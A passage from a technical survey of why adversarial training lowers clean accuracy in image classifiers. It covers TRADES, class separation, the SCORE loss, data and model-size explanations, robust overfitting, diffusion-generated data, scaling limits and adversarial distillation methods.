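A second line of theory starts from the errors themselves. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of images that a permitted attack can make the classifier get wrong, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. No image belongs to both groups, so the two shares can be added. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under the 20-step attack, has a natural error of 12.7% and a measured boundary error of 41.5%.

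The equation holds for every classifier and does not imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an example in which they can't both be zero. Let $x$ be a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and divide this interval into strips of width ε whose labels alternate, starting with negative. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips. A point at 0.13 is positive, and moving it to 0.09 puts it in a negative strip. Every point lies within 0.1 of a strip with the other label.

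| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strips exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The accurate classifier fails on every point under attack, and the most robust one gives an output that doesn't depend on its input. The example is extreme because the attack also changes the true class, so the answers counted as the accurate classifier's errors are correct for the moved points.

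Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design a training method, TRADES, with a separate term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for the clean image and $f(x')$ its output for the attacked one. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the two outputs and doesn't use the true label. Standard adversarial training has only one term, which compares the output for the attacked image with the true label. The attack has to start at a small random offset from the clean image, because at the clean image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

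The coefficient $1/\lambda$, which later papers often write as β, weights a change of output under attack relative to an error on a clean image. Suppose a network's logits are (4, 1, 0) for a clean image of a cat and (2, 2, 0) after the attack. The ordinary loss is 0.07, and the KL divergence between the two outputs, a common choice for the right-hand term, is 0.52. The total is 0.58 with a coefficient of 1 and 3.18 with a coefficient of 6, where almost all of it comes from the change under attack. In the strip example, a coefficient near zero gives the classifier that follows the strips, and a very large one gives the classifier that always answers "positive".

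Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Coefficient $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the coefficient rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.6. Zhang and colleagues take these results as confirmation of their theory. The results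 do confirm that the coefficient trades one accuracy for the other, but varying one coefficient in one method can't show that every other method faces the same trade-off.

### How far apart the classes are

Both artificial examples have classes that touch or overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real image classes do too. For each training and test image, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. If an attacker can change any image by up to ε, two images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart to ensure that the attacker can't turn both into the same image.

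| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test-training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The closest pair of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images differs by 54 brightness levels in at least one colour value, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Yang and colleagues set aside a few exceptions in SVHN and the ImageNet subset, mostly duplicate images with conflicting labels. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on cutting the cost of classification, reports no such duplicates in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet. Conflicting duplicates make perfect accuracy impossible, but at these rates they can't explain a loss of several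 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes lie at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to disturbances smaller than $r$. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a disturbance smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who moves an image by 8 levels leaves it at most 8 levels from its own class and at least 46 from any other.

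These distances also change slowly as the image changes. Yang and colleagues call this "locally Lipschitz", meaning that near each image the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. A classifier can therefore be accurate without its outputs changing sharply between nearby images.

The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image in each class. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, and the measured separation doesn't guarantee that this rule classifies new images correctly. An unseen cat may be 56 levels from the nearest training dog and further from the nearest training cat. The measurements establish that some function classifies all the collected images correctly and robustly, apart from the few exceptions, but a lookup table of those images and their neighbourhoods would do that too.

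Yang and colleagues use their result to answer Tsipras and colleagues. They point out that the artificial distribution isn't separated, because its noise has no upper limit and its strong feature is sometimes wrong. Real images are separated at the usual perturbation limits, so they conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic.

This conclusion goes further than the measurements allow, because samples from the artificial distribution would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest pair would be about 4 apart in L-infinity distance, compared with a 2ε of 0.12. This distance is the largest of all the feature differences, and among 10,000 noisy differences at least one is nearly always large. A lookup table would be accurate and robust on these 50,000 examples, yet the theorem would still hold for new ones. Wide gaps between collected images therefore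 can't rule out a forced trade-off on unseen images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They measured samples, and a guarantee for the whole distribution requires assuming that the samples represent it. They expect close pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

On training images, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93.5% robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, it had 83.51% and 43.51%. An ordinary neural network can therefore be nearly both accurate and robust on the 50,000 images it was trained on, and most of the shortfall appears on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to generalisation, and stresses the amount of training data.

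The same experiments show that clean and robust accuracy can rise together. Raising the TRADES coefficient from 1 to 3 on CIFAR-10 increased clean accuracy from 84.96% to 85.55% and robust accuracy from 43.66% to 46.63%. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, at the higher coefficient raised them further, to 86.43% and 49.01%. At least some of the networks in this literature could therefore improve on both measures at once. Even with dropout, clean accuracy remained far below the 93.81% of the ordinary network in the same comparison.

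### Requiring the same prediction at every nearby image

The loss function may cause part of the conflict. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the fact that some images are ambiguous. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of each class given an image, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's estimate. Standard adversarial training then amounts to minimising

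$$R_{\text{standard}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} KL\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\right],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted disturbed images. The target stays fixed at the probabilities for the original image, even where the true probabilities change. Pang and colleagues propose the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, in which the target moves with the image:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} KL\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\right]$$

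Suppose an image has a 90% probability of being a cat and a 10% probability of being a dog, and a permitted disturbance changes these to 80% and 20%. A network that outputs the correct probabilities for both images has an error of 0.037 under the standard loss on the disturbed image and a SCORE of zero. A network that outputs 90% and 10% for both has a standard loss of zero and a SCORE of 0.044. The standard loss is therefore lower for the network whose probabilities are wrong on the disturbed image. Pang and colleagues call the standard requirement local invariance and their own local equivariance. They regard local invariance as an overcorrection that makes networks too smooth.

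Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on photographs, because that requires knowing how the true probabilities change from pixel to pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate those changes and found the estimates too noisy. They turned instead to a bound that holds if a proper distance between distributions, one that obeys the triangle inequality, replaces the KL divergence:

$$|R_{\text{standard}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{standard}} + C$$

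The constant $C$ is the largest change in the true probabilities within each image's permitted neighbourhood, averaged over images. Lowering the standard error also lowers the upper bound on SCORE, so ordinary adversarial training is justified up to a point. Once the standard error drops below $C$, further training raises the lower bound on SCORE and makes the network smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example with $C$ at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the standard error reached roughly that value, even though the standard error kept falling.

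Proper distances trained poorly, so Pang and colleagues used the squared error between the two distributions, to which a version of the bound still applies. They compared it with the KL divergence for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging over five runs. They capped the loss in the squared-error runs.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
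| | squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| | squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

Both methods improved on both measures, by at most 2.3 points. With a WideResNet-28-10 and one million synthetic images, the squared error with a TRADES coefficient of 3 gave 88.61% clean accuracy and 61.04% AutoAttack accuracy. The earlier method gave 85.97% and 60.73%. Much of that gain seems to come from the smaller coefficient. At a coefficient of 6, the squared error gave 86.64% clean accuracy, only 0.7 points above the earlier method, and 60.78% AutoAttack accuracy.

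SCORE changes the training loss but not the test. Robust accuracy counts only the top prediction, which in the cat example is "cat" both before and after the disturbance, so a network that outputs the true probabilities passes. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable class never changes within the permitted neighbourhood, and under this assumption the true probabilities are also optimal for the usual test. The assumption excludes the cases in which Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off, because a change of 2η usually reverses the most probable label in their dataset. There, the classifier with a SCORE of zero would be the Bayes-optimal one, which has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy on the usual test. This classifier would count as robust under the new definition, although it would be just as easy to attack.

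Some images could belong to more than one class, so even the best possible classifier makes some errors. This minimum error is called Bayes error, and work on it treats ambiguity as a limit on robustness too. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes between requiring the correct class at every nearby image and requiring only that the prediction stay the same around a correctly classified image. The first is harder to satisfy when labels are uncertain. A constant prediction alone would be too weak a requirement, because a classifier that gives every image the same label would meet it, yet might be right on only one image in ten when there are ten classes. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives a similar upper limit for a looser standard that allows a different prediction on a small share of nearby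 images. How much these limits matter for photographs depends on how often the true class is uncertain within 8/255 of an image, which can't be determined from the labels in a standard dataset.

Pang and colleagues' definition of robustness reconciles it with accuracy on average over the whole data distribution. They do not claim to have removed the trade-off in practice, and they expect a conflict to remain when a network has too few training images.

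## Whether limited data, model size or training cause it

A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist even if adversarial training never produces it. There may be too few training images to identify it, the network may be too small to represent it, or the training procedure may produce a worse one. Each explanation can be tested. If there are too few images, adding more should reduce the loss of clean accuracy in a network of the same size. If the network is too small, a larger one should lose less clean accuracy when trained on the same images. If the procedure is the cause, changing it should reduce the loss even with the same images and network.

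### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial dataset with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example is $x = y\theta^* + \sigma g$, where $y$ is the label, $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers with Euclidean length $\sqrt{d}$, and $g$ is random noise. The classes are two clouds centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, so learning to classify means estimating $\theta^*$. A simple estimate $w$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples, and the classifier answers with the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its accuracy against an attacker who may change every number by up to ε is

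$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta^* - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $w$ and $\|w\|_2$ is its length. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy. Suppose that $d$ = 10,000, every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. Typical values are then:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | about 0% |
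| 4 | over 99.99% | about 30% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | about 99.6% |

With one training example, each of the 10,000 entries of $w$ is badly wrong. These errors are unrelated to the noise in a new example, so they largely cancel. The attacker makes them add up by shifting each entry of the new example against the sign of the matching entry of $w$.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the averaging classifier needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples to be robust in a setting where one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. They also proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

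The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the data's structure. In a second artificial dataset, every feature is exactly +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value undoes any attack that changes each feature by less than 1. One example is then enough for robustness as well. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. MNIST's nearly black-and-white images may partly explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy so little on that dataset.

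On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. That agrees with the theory. But the theorem is about robust accuracy, and in the table above clean accuracy is nearly perfect throughout. If a shortage of examples explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, it must do so in a way the theorem doesn't describe.

### How correct extra data can raise the error

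*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes such a mechanism in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The simplest case has three inputs. Suppose the true weights are (4, 0, 3), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with the label 3.

1. The example fixes the third weight at 3 and leaves the other two free. Among all the weights that fit, the method picks those with the smallest length, (0, 0, 3). The first weight is off by 4 and the other two are right.
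2. Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 4. The first two weights must add up to 4, and the shortest solution splits this equally, giving (2, 2, 3).
3. The first weight is now off by only 2, but the second, which was right, is also off by 2.
4. Each weight's squared error counts in proportion to the mean square of its input. If this is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, the average squared error was 16 × 1 = 16 before the new example and is 4 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 44 after it.

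With mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and positive true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the extra example raises the error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

When $\theta_2$ is zero, as in the example, the condition reduces to $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. The new label is correct, and the true weights fit both examples exactly. The error rises because the preference for small-norm solutions puts some of the weight on the wrong directions. A third example that determined the remaining direction would let the fit recover the true weights, so the harm depends on having too little data.

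A second case is closer to adversarial training because its added points are slightly disturbed copies of the samples, unlike the added point in the first case. The true function is a staircase, and a smooth curve through a few samples is nearly a straight line, which approximates the staircase well overall. Adding points just beside each sample, at the same height, flattens the curve there. Because the curve must stay smooth, it then moves away from the staircase where samples are rare.

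On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as they used more labelled images. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped with few images and hurt with many. Both results can be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for a weak enough attacker, the gap in clean accuracy first widens with more data, then narrows, and disappears in the limit. For a strong attacker, whose changes alter the true class, a gap remains however much data there is.

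### Robust self-training

If the harm comes from too little data, unlabelled images might help, since they are easier to collect. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, then uses it as a clean teacher to label the unlabelled ones. A second network trains adversarially on both sets, with losses on clean and attacked images. For linear regression with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the resulting model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

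They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, a limit of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, standard attack loss | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
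| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy, whichever adversarial loss it used. In the theorem it removes the trade-off, but here it only reduced it. The ordinary network also benefits from the unlabelled images, so the fair comparison is with the 96.4% clean accuracy it reaches when trained on them. On that basis, robust self-training with the standard adversarial loss lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy, down from 7.9 without self-training.

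Adversarial training against some disturbances did not reduce clean accuracy. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

### Network size

Even unlimited data would not help a network that can't represent a robust classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an artificial example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5. With 40,000 features, three classifiers compare as follows:

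| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one feature | 51% | 51% |
| Sign of the sum of all features | 99.997% | about 0% |
| Round every feature to +1 or −1, then take the sign of the sum | 99.997% | 99.997% |

For a positive example, the features add up to about 800, and the attacker can subtract 20,000. Rounding undoes the attack, because +1 lowered to 0.5 still rounds to +1. A linear classifier can only weight the features and add them up, so it can't round them. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier comes close to the robust accuracy of the rounding classifier. Among linear classifiers that add up some subset of the features, the error rate under attack plus a fixed power of the clean error rate is always at least 1. So there is a trade-off within this simple class, although the task doesn't require one.

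Rounding takes little computation, so Nakkiran also built a case where robustness requires a great deal. One faint feature gives the label directly, and the other features determine the label only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier uses the faint feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the function.

These examples prove that limited capacity can cause a trade-off, but they don't show how large that trade-off is for photographs. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, summarises later theory consistent with this: the less a classifier's output may change for a given change in the input, the more parameters it needs to fit its training data.

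A small network should therefore have a worse trade-off. An ordinary classifier needs the right answer at each training image, while a robust one needs it throughout a box that extends 8 brightness levels in every direction around the image. A boundary that separates the images may still cut through many of the boxes, and going around them takes a more complicated boundary. A network that can't form such a boundary will get some images wrong, and the training loss pushes it to use its capacity on the attacked versions. The narrow CIFAR-10 network described earlier lost 12.6 points of clean accuracy and the wider one lost about 8, which fits this pattern, although their training also differed. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) found that a small MobileNet-V2 failed to learn nearly six times as many training images robustly as a WideResNet-34-10 did. This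 matters for distillation because the student is often small.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that during adversarial training, robust test accuracy peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then falls for the rest of training while robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise. They call this robust overfitting.

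| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from around the peak in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues could choose when to stop using only 1,000 images held out from training. With early stopping, standard adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10 reached 57.7% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, slightly above the published TRADES result of 56.6%. Much of the apparent improvement from new training losses had come from stopping at a good time. The gain reported for robust self-training calls for the same caution, because its baseline of 45.8% is far below what early stopping achieves.

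Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy, but it still fell with further training. Only adding unlabelled images improved significantly on early stopping, raising the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 59.8%, which suggests that limited data is a cause.

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy, so it can't directly explain the loss of accuracy on clean images. Preventing it may even lower clean accuracy slightly. The leaderboard network of Rice and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-20, has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is 9.4 points higher than that of the older network of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower. The comparison is loose because the networks also differ in size.

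### Interference between clean and attacked images

A training step that lowers the loss on attacked images may raise it on clean ones. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of the clean loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the attacked loss is (−2, 1). Their average is (−0.5, 0.5). A small step against this average lowers the attacked loss but raises the clean loss, because it increases the first weight. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) measures such conflicts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by combining the sizes of the two gradients with the angle between them. It proposes these conflicts as a reason not to mix the two losses in a fixed ratio.

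Part of the conflict may come from how some losses make the outputs for clean and attacked images agree. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) explains this for a single linear layer with weights $W$. If the layer turns a clean image into $z$, it turns the attacked image into $z' = z + W^T\delta$, where $\delta$ is the disturbance added by the attack. A loss that penalises only the distance between $z$ and $z'$ pulls each towards the other. Pulling $z'$ towards $z$ reduces the effect of the disturbance, as intended, but pulling $z$ towards $z'$ contaminates the clean representation with it.

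The gradients of the clean and adversarial losses don't always conflict. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that standard adversarial training fails to fit images with random labels because its gradient changes abruptly as the weights change. Adding the clean loss made the gradient steadier early in training, and the model then fit the random labels.

A measured conflict between the gradients of the two losses is also weak evidence about its cause. When training on the sum of two losses converges, their gradients are equal and opposite unless both are zero. Opposed gradients would therefore appear near the end of training whether the cause was the data, the network's size or something else.

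*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives better evidence that training itself can fail, using an artificial dataset. Some features in the dataset separate the classes by a simple pattern and others by a more complex one, and a classifier needs both to be fully robust to larger attacks. Adversarially trained networks used only the simple features when the attacks were small. When the attacks were large enough to defeat those features, training produced a classifier with 50% clean and robust accuracy instead of one that also used the complex features.

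### What generated images achieved

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested the data explanation by adding images from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in steps. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained the diffusion model only on the dataset's own training images. The first row for each dataset gives results for an earlier network of the same design, trained without generated images.

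| WideResNet-70-16 at 8/255 | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| | 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| | 5 million | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| | 1 million | 70.21% | 38.69% |
| | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.67% |

Both accuracies rose substantially while the network stayed the same size, which could not happen if the images fixed the trade-off. The networks in the rows with more images also trained for longer, so the number of images doesn't account for all of the difference. The quality of the images also mattered. An earlier network of this design had 88.54% clean and 64.20% AutoAttack accuracy with a million images from an older diffusion model, even though it trained for twice as many epochs as the network in the one-million-image row for CIFAR-10.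 Wang and colleagues also report that images from the better generator eliminate robust overfitting.

The gain suggests that adversarial training had been making poor use of the CIFAR-10 images it already had, not simply that the dataset was too small. A generator that has seen only the 50,000 training images can't add information about cats and dogs that those images lack, except through assumptions built into its design. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small pictures from ImageNet, outside information helped much more. A million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62%, while using a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 65.19%.

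Diffusion models can also help by guiding what the classifier learns internally. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and finds consistent improvements across datasets beyond those from generated images. This again suggests that a better training signal can make up for part of an apparent shortage of data.

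### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and computation could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss on test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

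$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. Doubling either shrinks its term by about 15%. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

The formula helps to separate the effects of network size and data. It implied that the 267-million-weight network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its 50 million images. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy, 0.9 points higher than the larger network, with nearly the same clean accuracy (93.11%). With high-quality images, the best plan is to increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate. The largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained, with 366 million weights, leads RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with 93.68% clean and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy.

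For perfect generated images, the fitted value of $E$ is 0.48, or a robust accuracy of about 90%. For one of the best generators tested, it is 0.56, or about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. They extrapolate these figures far beyond their experiments and assume that training methods stay the same. The ceiling also applies only to robust accuracy. The loss in the formula mixes errors on clean and attacked images, so the researchers don't predict whether the gap in clean accuracy would ever close.

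### Attacked images that people also misclassify

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. The team members' average accuracy was about 25% lower than on the clean versions.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one rater did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Other invalid images showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

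If people got all the other 7,371 attacked images right, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because only three people took part, all from the team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Assuming they would get every remaining image right also favours them.

Even so, the finding weakens the argument, used by both Nakkiran and Raghunathan and colleagues, that people prove a classifier with no trade-off exists, because a person's answer can also change at 8/255. It also shows a limit of the class-separation measurements, since an attacked picture of a horse can look like a dog even when no real dog picture in the dataset is close to it. For these images, a test that accepts only the original label penalises a classifier for giving the same answer as people. The problem may also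 affect training, as Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used there can produce an image that people might take for either a dog or a horse. But 1,902 of the 2,629 images were valid, so most of the network's failures under attack are real.

### How much of the loss remains

On CIFAR-10, generated images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 by 8.0 points. Measured against ordinary WideResNet-28-10 networks, which reach 94.8% to 96.0%, the loss in clean accuracy fell from between 9.5 and 10.7 points to between 1.5 and 2.8, a reduction of about three quarters or more. On CIFAR-100, the loss fell from 19.9 points to 5.5, measured against an ordinary accuracy of 80.75%. The remaining loss is probably larger than these figures, because the ordinary networks were smaller and were trained without generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues put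 the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 classifier at about 100%, some six points above their own robust network.

Gains in clean accuracy have become small. The network with 366 million weights used six times as many distinct generated images as the best network of Wang and colleagues, and its robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher, but its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

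More data, better generated images and larger networks have thus removed most of the measured accuracy loss on the two CIFAR datasets, so a trade-off as large as the one seen in 2018 is probably not inherent in the images. The separate effects of these changes are hard to distinguish, because better generated images also change what a network can learn from the original ones. A small loss may still be unavoidable, especially if some attacks really do change an image's class. A ResNet-18 or MobileNet-V2 trained on the original 50,000 images has neither the capacity nor the additional data behind these results, so its loss has to be reduced in some other way.

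## Distillation from one robust teacher

Adversarial distillation trains a small network to match a larger one that is already robust. The student still learns from attacked images, but the teacher's soft labels replace some or all of the true labels.

Soft labels help because the true label can be too hard a target for a small network. When an attack makes a cat look partly like a dog, the cross-entropy with the true label is still lowest when the student gives "cat" a probability of 1. A robust teacher might give the same picture 70% for cat and 25% for dog, which a small network can match more easily.

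### Four distillation losses

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) describes the main methods in a common notation. Let $f_T$ and $f_S$ be the output probabilities of the teacher and the student, $x$ the clean image, $x'$ the attacked image and $y$ the true label.

Goldblum and colleagues introduced ARD (adversarially robust distillation) in 2020. The attack is the usual one, which raises the student's cross-entropy with the true label. Training then moves the student's output for the attacked image towards the teacher's output for the clean one:

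$$\text{attack: } \max_{x'} CE\big(y, f_S(x')\big) \qquad \text{training: } \min_\theta KL\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big)$$

RSLAD, which Zi and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps this training loss but also uses it for the attack, so the true label disappears altogether:

$$\text{attack: } \max_{x'} KL\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big) \qquad \text{training: } \min_\theta KL\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big)$$

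Introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), from Zhu and colleagues, addresses the risk that the teacher is wrong about images perturbed to fool the student. Like ARD, it uses the true label to generate these images. It then uses the teacher's confidence on each perturbed image to estimate how reliable the teacher is, and weights the distillation loss accordingly.

AdaAD, which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, gives the attacked image to both networks. The attack looks for the image on which their outputs differ most, and training reduces that difference:

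$$\text{attack: } \max_{x'} KL\big(f_T(x')\,\|\,f_S(x')\big) \qquad \text{training: } \min_\theta KL\big(f_T(x')\,\|\,f_S(x')\big)$$

| Method | Image given to the teacher | What the attack increases | Role of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | clean | student's error on the true label | attack only |
| RSLAD | clean | student's distance from the teacher's clean output | none |
| IAD | attacked, to estimate reliability | student's error on the true label | guides the attack |
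| AdaAD | attacked | distance between the two outputs for the same image | none |

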